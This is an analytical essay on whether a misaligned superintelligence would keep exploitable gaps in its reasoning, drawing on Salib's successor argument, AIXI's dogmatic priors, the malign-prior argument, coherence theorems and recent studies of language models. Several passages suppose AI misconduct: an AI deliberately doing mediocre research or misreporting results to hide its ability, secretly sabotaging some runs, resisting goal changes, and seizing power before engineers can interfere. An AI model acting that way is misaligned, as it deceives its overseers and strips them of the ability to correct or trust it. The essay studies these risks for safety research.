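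Philosophy matters to an AI designing a successor because the successor will face situations that its designer never considered. For example, an AI that wants interesting conversations would have to decide whether a conversation between two of its own copies counts. If it decides carelessly, it may build a successor that spends its time talking to copies of itself, when the original AI wanted to talk with others. A paperclip maximizer has a simpler goal, but it must still decide how small a paperclip can be.

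Developers also get little feedback on alignment. They find out quickly when a new model writes bad code, but it is much harder to find out whether the model would stay loyal once it was powerful enough to rebel, because the only conclusive test is to give it that power. A misaligned AI building something smarter than itself would have the same problem.

The available measurements fit this argument. Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports that when models are asked to design an experiment or propose new research ideas, their output often needs major changes. The essay adds that progress on such work is hard to measure, so most researchers probably rely on their own daily experience with the models. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving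 on tasks that are hard to score, so slow feedback hasn't stopped progress altogether.

Minds can learn more than they are rewarded for. Evolution never rewarded anyone for philosophy or number theory, but abilities that helped our ancestors for other reasons turned out to be useful for both. Training on mathematics and code might similarly give an AI general habits of careful thought. How reassuring this is depends on how well you think human philosophy has gone. After more than fifty years, philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and an AI that was merely better at philosophy than they are could still get it wrong.

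Even if a superintelligence made philosophical mistakes, people would struggle to exploit them. People lack the same feedback whose absence left the AI confused, so they may not know which of its beliefs is wrong. The AI could also lose almost everything it wanted through a mistake without anyone else gaining an advantage.

### A successor that wants something else

The usual account of a dangerous AI includes a reason for it to improve itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that whatever you want, you can probably achieve more of it by being smarter.

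People fear building something much smarter than themselves because it might not share their goals and they might not be able to stop it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a misaligned AI has the same reason to fear building a smarter successor. If the AI can't solve the alignment problem, it may prefer to remain as it is.

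A rough calculation shows when caution would make sense. Say that an AI has a 40% chance of achieving its goal as it is, a 90% chance with a faithful successor, and no chance with an unfaithful one. If *p* is the probability that the successor turns out faithful, the AI does better by building it only if

0.9 × *p* > 0.4

so *p* must be above about 44%. An AI that was good at programming but bad at alignment might reasonably decide that its odds were worse than that. These percentages are made up, but the structure is general. The better an AI's prospects already are, the less reason it has to gamble on a successor.

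Salib doubts that upgrading itself would be safer for the AI than building a separate system. In a version of the argument for the Alignment Forum, he points out that an AI whose goals changed during an upgrade wouldn't want to change them back, because it would then want to protect the new ones. The AI might be able to see the change coming and stop in time, but he isn't sure that it could unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what the numbers inside a neural network do.

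Refusing to build a successor on these grounds may be the best choice available, so it is not a weakness in the sense used here. The weakness would be an inability to build a successor that shares the AI's goals. If the AI didn't realise it had this weakness and built one anyway, it would lose control of its creation. That would be a disaster for the AI but not obviously good for people, who would then face a more capable system with different goals that they hadn't chosen.

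Salib's argument also depends on timing. On the Lawfare podcast, he said that runaway self-improvement is less of a danger if AIs understand its risks before they are able to improve themselves. Current models can presumably follow the argument, since people have been writing about it online for years, yet they help to build their successors. This suggests that understanding the problem won't automatically make an AI reluctant to build a successor, though it isn't strong evidence against Salib, because today's models may have no lasting goals to protect.

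### Ways around the AI's alignment problem

An AI could avoid most of the problem by copying itself. A copy with the same weights should have the same dispositions, and a thousand copies on faster chips could do far more than one. But if the AI wants its own reward button pressed, each copy may want its own button pressed, and the copies could become rivals. This risk would be smaller for an AI with a simple, impersonal goal, such as maximizing paperclips. Copies also share the original's flaws, so copying would increase the AI's power without improving its judgment.

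It might instead improve in small steps and check its goals after each one. This works if the checks are good, but small risks add up. If every step has an independent 99% chance of leaving the goals intact, the chance that they survive 69 steps is

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%

The AI could keep an old copy of itself to inspect each new version and veto any that had drifted. But the old copy would eventually supervise something much smarter than itself, which human overseers already find difficult.

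A better method would be for the AI to understand the system it was changing. The *If Anyone Builds It* page suggests that an AI might become smart enough to read and edit its own "mess of weights", or might design a much more comprehensible kind of AI to replace itself. It could then see whether an edit affected its goals, or perhaps prove that it didn't, although such proofs run into difficulties in mathematical logic. This reply is persuasive only for an AI that is already brilliant at AI research, so a gap in AI design skill would also make the AI's alignment problem worse.

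The AI might also decide that waiting is worse than building a successor. Suppose it expects a rival to build something stronger within a year, which would cut its chance of succeeding without a successor from 40% to 5%. If the other numbers stay the same, building a successor is worthwhile when 0.9 × *p* > 0.05, or when *p* is above about 6%. Competition could therefore push a cautious AI to accept very poor odds, much as it does with AI companies. And if some AIs refuse to upgrade while others don't care whether their goals survive, those that don't care may be the first to become superintelligent.

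The AI also may not get to decide whether it improves itself. One commenter on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier*, an online essay about whether a takeover would be easier than self-improvement, expects AI to be capable of taking over before it can build a more powerful AI that perfectly shares its values. The commenter isn't reassured by this, because once AIs are smart enough to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. A misaligned AI that hadn't solved its own alignment problem might still be powerful enough to defeat people first and work on the problem later, when engineers could no longer interfere.

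### Unable, unwilling or forbidden

An AI may fail to produce better AI because its makers have stopped it from helping, even if it has the ability. If reports that Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI research are accurate, the company restricted what the model would do for its users, which is no evidence about what the model can do. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's own use of AI, so models from the same developer can evidently be useful for this work. Such a restriction also protects people only while it is in place. The developer can remove it, and a thief who copied the weights might be able to train it away.

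A misaligned AI might also fail on purpose. If Salib is right about its incentives, an AI that feared its successor could do mediocre research, misreport a promising result, or recommend an experiment it knew would be useless. Its makers would see poor judgement and might conclude it was harmless. But if it later found a safe way to pass on its goals, or came to fear a rival more than a successor, it could suddenly show the ability it had hidden.

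## What the range of possible minds shows

A much wider range of minds may be possible than people have met, and some of them might be powerful but permanently unable to do certain things. A machine that can hack into anything but can't design another machine, for example, sounds odd to people because nearly all the minds they have met are human.

### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman named this range in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). He argued against drawing one line between things that have minds and things that don't, and proposed studying the many designs that minds could have. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, included the animals that evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people could build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equated minds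 with software and concluded that there are infinitely many.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the minds whose design fits into a trillion bits number about 2 to the power of a trillion, a figure with some 300 billion digits. He concluded that a claim that all of these minds share some property has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has it has as many chances to be true. Gyges quotes the argument at length in *Counting Arguments and AI*.

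One counterexample would refute the claim that no powerful mind has a permanent gap in its reasoning. Yudkowsky accepts on Arbital that the space of possible minds probably contains counterexamples. One candidate is any superintelligent program running inside a second program that shuts it down whenever it reads a certain sentence. This design isn't contradictory, although the inner program might find a way to remove the outer one.

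The size of the range of possible minds does not by itself explain how a capable mind could come to have a gap in its reasoning or why it would keep one. An idealized agent that mathematicians have studied in detail helps explain both.

### An agent that considers every computable world

The agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. Before it has seen anything, it gives each world ν a weight of 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world. A world with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. AIXI's overall prediction is the weighted sum

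ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^−K(ν) × ν(percepts | actions)

over all these worlds. Worlds that predict badly lose influence as the evidence comes in. AIXI then chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward according to ξ, counting distant rewards for less. It is therefore an expected utility maximiser of the purest kind.

AIXI uses an earlier method of prediction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. If a program generates a sequence of bits, the number of bits the method gets wrong is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

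A program's length depends on the language it is written in (formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program). This hardly matters for prediction, because translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits and so a limited number of errors. But AIXI also has to act, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of language can be disastrous for an agent.

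### A fear that no evidence corrects

A prior is what an agent believes before it has any evidence. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) that a program can carry out. They then choose a programming language in which one world has a very short program. This world behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of worlds while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it gets zero reward forever.

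A small version needs only two slot machines. The red one pays 0.3 per pull on average and the blue one pays 0.9. The policy is always to play red. In Leike and Hutter's construction the nasty world gets a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture gets ε/2, where ε is any small number. With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, so the agent is about 91% sure that it is in the nasty world. Once it knows what red pays, its options look like this:

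red: 0.91 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.3

blue: 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × (1 at most) = 0.09 at most

So the agent plays red. After a million pulls it is still 91% sure, because both hypotheses predicted every pull equally well. Only playing blue could distinguish them, and the agent never plays blue. Watching a thousand other customers win on the blue machine would not help, since in the nasty world only the agent's own disobedience brings punishment.

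The bias behind this is small. When ε is 0.1, a program from the ordinary language needs only four extra bits to run in the rigged one. A pure predictor would recover from that after a few more mistakes, but the agent never recovers. Leike and Hutter also describe a dogmatic AIXI that guesses only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than chance. They show that AIXI with a bad enough prior can score close to the minimum on a formal measure of intelligence if a different prior defines the measure. If yet another prior defines it, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

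The dogmatic agent casts doubt on the idea that optimization will remove harmful flaws. Its choices are coherent, so no money pump works on it, and playing red is the best choice given its beliefs. Yudkowsky's taxi passenger could notice that $150 was gone, but this agent never notices a loss because it never sees what blue pays. An owner who knew about the dogma could exploit it by cutting the red machine's payout from 0.3 to just over 0.1, and the agent would keep playing it.

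The standard remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The slot machine player would soon pick a world where blue is harmless, try blue, and find out whether it is. But if blue really is harmful, trying it ruins the agent. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent that, whatever language it uses, eventually does about as well on average as any agent could from the same position. That position may be terrible, because exploring can lead the agent into a trap with very low rewards and no way out. The agent even tries actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

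Exploration is less of a problem where every mistake can eventually be undone. Leike and Hutter note that in a standard class of such worlds, an agent that looks increasingly far ahead learns to act optimally without an added incentive to explore. A false fear is most likely to last when testing it looks fatal. For example, a real AI might wrongly believe that contacting a certain network would get it shut down, and so never check. If its beliefs were less rigid than a dogmatic prior, it could still learn the truth indirectly by studying how the network works.

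### The anvil problem

AIXI also has a gap that doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of language. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't think the game is simulating him. Every world AIXI considers works like the game. It takes AIXI's actions as input and returns percepts, and nothing that happens in it can change how AIXI chooses. AIXI can't fix this by considering a world that contains AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not.

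Suppose AIXI could control a robot with access to an anvil. It could learn that anvils crush computers, including the one it runs on, and even predict that its sensory input would stop. But none of its hypotheses allows the anvil to damage its memory or judgement. *The Problem with AIXI* uses this example to argue that such an agent might destroy itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment, and finds the same assumption throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

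Hutter suggested having a person watch AIXI and press a reward button when it does the right thing. The person could lower the reward as soon as AIXI began to lift the anvil, and AIXI would then learn to avoid anvils, much as a toddler can learn to avoid a stove without understanding burns. This works only for dangers the person foresees, so an enemy who found a new way to damage the hardware might meet little resistance. One AIXI specialist replied to *The Problem with AIXI* that humans don't grasp death on any deeper level either.

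A natural repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as one long sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in a very simple world, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. A person would quickly spot the pattern, but for some sequences of actions the agent never reliably learns it. However, the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. A technical adjustment to the probabilities also lets it learn any world without randomness.

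Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a more thorough fix. They gave AIXI's hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that lets the hypotheses describe agents as complicated as AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, though it still needs unlimited computing power.

The anvil problem probably comes from AIXI's particular design, not from great intelligence. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about data centres, and the model can describe itself as running in one. It may not always use this information when it acts, but it can represent the danger to its hardware.

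### Reasoners inside a hypothesis

Christiano argued in 2016 that a simplicity-weighted prior could be "malign" even if nobody rigged the language. Some of its hypotheses would contain intelligent beings who might deliberately mislead whoever used the prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument step by step.

The prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones, so a program that simulates a universe for billions of years can count as a simple hypothesis. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. He estimates that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and an instruction to read off one cell as the program's output. A more cautious range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks a predictor facing an important decision would already have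 taken in at least a megabyte of information, so its surviving hypotheses would be long anyway, and specifying an inhabited universe would take up only a small part of one.

The inhabitants might find their physics so simple that they suspect their world is a hypothesis in somebody else's predictor. If they wanted influence over that person's world, they could work out which cells a short program would probably read, and write predictions in those cells. They would predict correctly until they were trusted, then lie when an important decision came up.

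To have an effect, the inhabitants must compete with honest hypotheses. An honest program must specify both the laws of physics and which observations to report, such as those of a particular camera on a particular planet. The inhabitants avoid some of this specification by aiming only at places where somebody is using a suitable version of the prior to make an important decision. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest would multiply their influence by a billion to a trillion, which is equivalent to making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

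One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then lies must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. Xu answers that the program contains only the laws of a universe, and the universe's inhabitants decide to lie. Another objection is that the influence of beings with different goals would cancel out. It might, but the simplest universe could outweigh the others. A hundred equally influential civilizations could also each act with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely interfered with one another.

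Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, raises a harder problem in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants can't observe which parts of their world the program reads. Suppose it has 80 instructions and each might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the inhabitants can't reduce by being clever because they have no evidence. Christiano replies that reading a particular camera on Earth would take an equally arbitrary rule. A civilization could also write its message in many places at once, such as in star-sized clumps of matter or with a quadrillion cameras. It would then need only a few of the possible rules to pick up the message.

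*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the inhabitants of a computable universe could influence the full prior but can't run it or simulate anyone who uses it, because it is uncomputable. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence that substitute, because it would penalize slow programs, and a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before it makes a prediction is extremely slow. A commenter responds that an expert on a government panel can guess how officials will choose whom to trust without simulating the government. That is a reasonable answer to the first half of the objection, but it doesn't explain why a practical substitute would give weight to such a slow program.

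Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument because he thought that if a sound method of reasoning takes the possibility of simulation seriously, perhaps everyone should. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he explains that the anvil problem helped to persuade him otherwise. Solomonoff's method doesn't include the assumption that it runs on a computer. Under its assumptions, the data could equally well come from inside a star, so it assigns a low probability to the data coming from a robot built by intelligent beings. A hypothesis in which somebody chose to simulate a decision maker makes such data more likely, and so gains probability that it doesn't deserve. Wyeth still sees many obstacles, and guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

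The argument is interesting mainly as an extreme example of how a mind could contain its own adversary. It is of little use to humans opposing an AI, because the beings who exploit the weakness live in another universe and have no reason to help us. It also depends on a style of reasoning that present systems don't use. One commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* doubts that an AI grown from a language model would reason so naively about where its observations come from. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject a version of Christiano's argument for systems that learn by imitating people.

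### From possible minds to likely ones

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can run it. A real system could at best approximate it, and different approximations might lose different flaws or add new ones. Critics of Solomonoff's method worry that its prior depends on the choice of language, and defenders usually answer that different priors converge as data accumulate. To the worry that the method is uncomputable, they usually answer that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two answers are in tension.

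Leike and Hutter call the languages behind their worst results unnatural, but this is only limited reassurance, because nobody can say which languages are natural. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who started from the probability that one universal machine simulates another and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. So there is no agreed way to measure how rare the dogmatic AIXIs are, even among AIXIs.

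Across the space of possible minds, lasting gaps in reasoning are also either nearly universal or very rare, depending on how we count. Suppose a flawless superintelligence is a program of some length, and we append 1,000 bits of instructions to it. There are about 10³⁰¹ ways to do this. If one in a million of them leaves the program working but with a lasting gap in its reasoning, the flawed versions outnumber the original by about 10²⁹⁵ to one. But if we weight programs by simplicity, as AIXI does, all those flawed versions together have only a millionth of the original's weight. And if most of the additions do nothing, then even in a plain count, most of the extended programs behave exactly like the flawless one.

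Gyges calls reasoning from the size of the range of possible minds a counting argument, and compares it to a favourite creationist argument that evolution couldn't have produced a working protein because one is extremely unlikely to appear by chance. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random, and working designs tend to resemble each other. The human proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% the same. AI developers don't pick minds at random either. A large untrained neural network produces noise, and developers get useful ones by training on human data and building on earlier systems.

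Gyges criticizes the claim that an AI would almost certainly have goals hostile to people because most possible goals are. The same criticism applies to anyone who expects a superintelligence to have a gap in its reasoning because so many possible minds do. Yudkowsky treats goals and gaps differently because he thinks training and self-improvement work against wasteful flaws, while nothing comparable pushes an AI toward human goals. That may be right, but it is a claim about how AIs develop, and the number of possible minds doesn't support it. His exception for known algorithms run on enormous computers is also about how an AI comes to exist.

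Working designs can cluster and still have gaps. Every vertebrate eye has a spot with no light-sensitive cells, where the optic nerve passes through the retina. Octopus eyes work well without this blind spot, so a better design was possible, but evolution kept modifying the eye vertebrates already had. If developers keep building on one family of neural networks, the whole family could share a flaw in the same way. An opponent might prefer this to very different minds, since a weakness found in an old model could still be present in models built from it.

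What the argument needs is a probability for each design that reflects how people build AI. Let P(*d*) be the chance that the first misaligned superintelligence has design *d*, supposing that there is one, and let *g*(*d*) be 1 if that design has a lasting gap and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P(gap) = Σ P(*d*) × *g*(*d*)

Designs that nobody would ever build add nothing to this sum, however many there are. P(*d*) depends on which training methods developers use, which flaws those methods remove, and how an AI changes itself afterwards. Today's systems provide some evidence about these probabilities, but they are weaker than a superintelligence, and developers may train later systems very differently.

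The existence of flawed designs matters more to engineers who want to put a weakness into an AI on purpose, as Casper imagines, because they can make a flawed design more likely by choosing to build one. They would still have to find a way to train a system with that weakness, and the system would have to keep it.

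## Whether pressure for competence removes inconsistent choices

AI developers train and test designs, and mostly keep the ones that work. Yudkowsky expects this pressure to remove inconsistent choices, since an agent whose choices lead it to ride taxis in a circle wastes money. Bales went through the argument step by step in 2023 and concluded that it fails, although he accepts a weaker version. Researchers have since tried to measure whether more capable language models are also more consistent, but some of their results seem to conflict.

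### The four axioms

The argument rests on four axioms, or rules about preferences between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 20% chance of staying dry without an umbrella and an 80% chance of getting wet.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects. It either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
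- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

The taxi passenger breaks transitivity, and people with the Allais preferences break independence. Mathematicians have proved that any agent obeying all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. So if everyone who breaks an axiom is vulnerable to money pumps, and developers work hard enough to make AI competent, advanced AI should end up as an expected utility maximiser.

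Even if this conclusion were true, we couldn't use it alone to predict an AI's behaviour, because any behaviour, including the taxi passenger's, fits some utility function. Bales thinks we would first have to add an assumption about what the AI is likely to want.

### Two axioms in doubt

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest thing is a case that Bales takes from Gustafsson. Suppose an AI prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B than accept any risk of C, however small. It holds a ticket that gives A with a probability of 90% and C otherwise. It will happily swap this for a guaranteed A minus one penny. It will also pay the full penny if the risk of C is 1%, or 0.01%, or one in a trillion. (This assumes that A minus a penny is still better than B.)

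The AI gets something for its penny, so this isn't a sure loss, though it may seem extravagant. Bales calls it quasi-exploitation and sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI to avoid it. For example, an AI built to promote wellbeing might consider the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could try to take advantage of this by promising infinite value in return for £100, but the AI would still have to consider that the swindler might be lying and that the £100 might do more good elsewhere.

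Completeness is more controversial. Some people can't choose between a week in Lisbon and a week in Norway, and still can't when the Lisbon trip comes with a free breakfast. If they were indifferent between the two trips, the breakfast would lead them to choose Lisbon. So they neither prefer one trip nor value the two equally, which means their preferences are incomplete.

A gap may allow a money pump unless the person refuses anything worse than an option they have already given up. Without that rule, someone holding the Lisbon trip with breakfast might swap it for Norway, having no preference against the swap, and then swap Norway for Lisbon without breakfast, losing the breakfast for nothing. Following the rule requires memory, so an opponent who could restore an AI from a saved copy between the two swaps might still succeed.

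According to Bales, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no money-pump argument for completeness works for advanced AI. Bales suspects that one does work for his purposes. He attributes part of the disagreement to their different aims, since Thornley asks whether an AI would really decide by maximising expected utility, while Bales asks only whether it would behave as if it did. An opponent would care less about this distinction than about whether the AI keeps track of the options it has turned down.

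### Circular votes and the price of immunity

Agents with intransitive preferences can be money-pumped, yet some successful organisations have such preferences. Bales gives the example of a three-member company board choosing between X, Y and Z.

| Board member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A company board can have circular preferences even if each member's ranking is sensible. Suppose the board has three members, and Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob to choose Z over X. Companies face ruthless competition, so Bales infers that this fault rarely does them much harm, or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He makes a similar point about democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and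 the one after that Z to X.

A board like this is exploitable, though usually by someone inside it. A chair who wants X can first hold a vote between Y and Z, which Y wins, and then one between Y and X, which X wins. A different order produces Y or Z. An AI made of several models that settle disagreements by voting could have the same problem, and anyone who controlled the order of the votes could control the result.

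Yudkowsky would probably reply that companies are a poor guide to a superintelligence, because nothing corrects a company's decisions the way traders correct its share price. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much correction an AI would get, and Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity to money pumps would usually outweigh the benefits.

Consistency has limited benefits because an agent may never meet anyone who can exploit a given inconsistency, and because a consistent agent can still be defrauded or threatened. For example, even if the taxi passenger's preferences are consistent, a swindler can lie about the fare.

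The costs start with effort. Engineers who spend a month making an AI's preferences consistent could have spent it teaching the AI about financial markets, which might save it more money. There is also the cost of computation. If an agent distinguishes only ten yes-or-no facts about the world, it has 1,024 possible states to consider. With 300 such facts there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent can make the problem manageable by lumping states together, but then it ignores differences that might matter. (An AI with circular preferences might also not want its successor to be consistent, since the successor would then pay for things the AI doesn't want.)

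Bales does accept that pressure for competence will push AI *toward* immunity, especially in situations it often encounters, and even more in those where exploitation is a serious risk. An ordinary money pump is therefore less likely to work on a superintelligence that deals with people every day, because it would be under pressure to fix exactly the faults that people might use. The Achilles heels that Casper describes are more likely to persist, because they do almost no harm until the rare moment when they matter.

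### How strong the push is

A result from evolutionary biology helps to show how much difference rarity makes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how traits spread during reinforcement learning and arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits in a population. In its simplest form it is

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

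where *z* measures the trait, *w* measures success, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to go together. A trait can therefore spread without helping at all, as long as it tends to appear in successful attempts. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They trained language models with a common reinforcement learning method and found that the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes they observed.

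Suppose a model shows an odd habit in 20% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. The average success rate is 52%, and the covariance between the habit and success is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.016. If training makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its success, the habit's share rises by 0.016 / 0.52, or about 3 percentage points, in one round. After ten rounds the habit appears in about 61% of attempts. The calculation is the same whether the habit is useful or a silly one that happens to accompany good work.

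By the same arithmetic, if a flaw makes the model fail in one attempt out of 10,000 that would otherwise have succeeded, each round of training reduces the odds that the model has the flaw by only 0.01%. Halving those odds would take about 6,900 rounds, and chance variation could easily outweigh so small an effect. If the flaw never shows up in training, its covariance with success may be zero, in which case training doesn't select against it.

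This supports the weaker claim over the idea that training will make an AI consistent everywhere. It doesn't prove that flaws will last, since an AI that can reason about itself might find a flaw that training missed. For example, the taxi passenger could work out that its preferences are circular without ever taking a taxi.

### Preferences that become more consistent

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable language models had more consistent preferences. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one utility function could account for the choices that each model said it would make across a wide range of scenarios. They also tested whether the models valued gambles consistently. If a model's choices imply that one outcome is worth 10 to it and another is worth 4, a fifty-fifty gamble between them should be worth 7.

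This is what Yudkowsky would predict, and it isn't trivial. A model that tossed a coin for each comparison would choose in a circle for about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. More options also create more opportunities for inconsistency. The number of sets of three grows from 120 with 10 options to about 166 million with 1,000.

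But the models only stated these choices. A model might have learned from its training data which outcomes people usually consider better, and repeat a fairly consistent ranking that has little influence on what it does. The researchers consider whether models merely parrot opinions, and conclude that the preferences are more than that. Even if they are right, a model could be consistent on thousands of ordinary comparisons and still have circular preferences among options that nobody thought to test.

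### The hot mess conjecture

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, conjectured in 2023 that as agents become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become more of a "hot mess" and a single goal describes it less well. He asked one group of people to rank various AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and separate groups to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

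The survey measures impressions, which could be misleading because we know a lot about a famous scientist's conflicting ambitions and very little about what an ant wants. However, Bales mentions some independent support, which is that humans break the axioms in various ways while many other animals at least roughly obey them. One explanation is that a more intelligent agent notices finer differences between outcomes, so it has more preferences to keep consistent.

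Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the conjecture on language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the authors. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

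The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Long reasoning often indicates a hard question, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence than the others, but about the same accuracy.

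Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but size had mixed effects on their error-incoherence, which fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers describe the rise as noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias shrank much faster than variance, so they seem to have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

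Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This prediction goes further than their measurements support. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance falls from 20 to 10, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50% even though random error has halved. METR's finding that public models can complete some 27-hour tasks half the time also suggests that random errors don't simply accumulate over a task. If one uncorrected mistake ruined a task and mistakes were equally likely in every hour of work, that success rate would require the chance of a mistake to be only about 2.5% an hour.

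A deliberate failure can also count as variance. Imagine a model that secretly sabotages its work in one run out of 20 and does the work perfectly in the others. If sabotage counts as 1 and good work as 0, the average is 0.05, so bias² is 0.0025 and variance is 0.0475, which gives an error-incoherence of 95%.

Some of the variance is easy to remove. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging is harder when an AI acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

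### Consistent preferences and erratic work

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they use "coherence" in different senses. *Utility Engineering* examines whether a model's preferences fit together, while *The Hot Mess of AI* examines whether repeated attempts go wrong in the same way. A model could rank every outcome consistently and still write different bugs each time it programs. Conversely, the taxi passenger makes the same circular trip every day, so its error-incoherence is zero, but its circular preferences let any taxi driver take its money.

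The results agree where the tasks they cover are most similar. Choosing between two described outcomes is usually a short, simple task, and larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions.

Bias is much more useful to an opponent than variance, because nobody can predict which way a random error will go. For the same reason, a hot mess could even be efficient in Yudkowsky's sense. An opponent who could keep trying could still benefit from random errors. An AI that wrongly approves a request 1% of the time, at random, has about a 63% chance of approving it at least once in 100 attempts. But an AI that remembered the earlier requests would probably become suspicious well before then.

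### What varied training favours

Training on many kinds of task might also give a model a more unified goal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with total computing power held fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, which means working out what will earn a high score and doing that.

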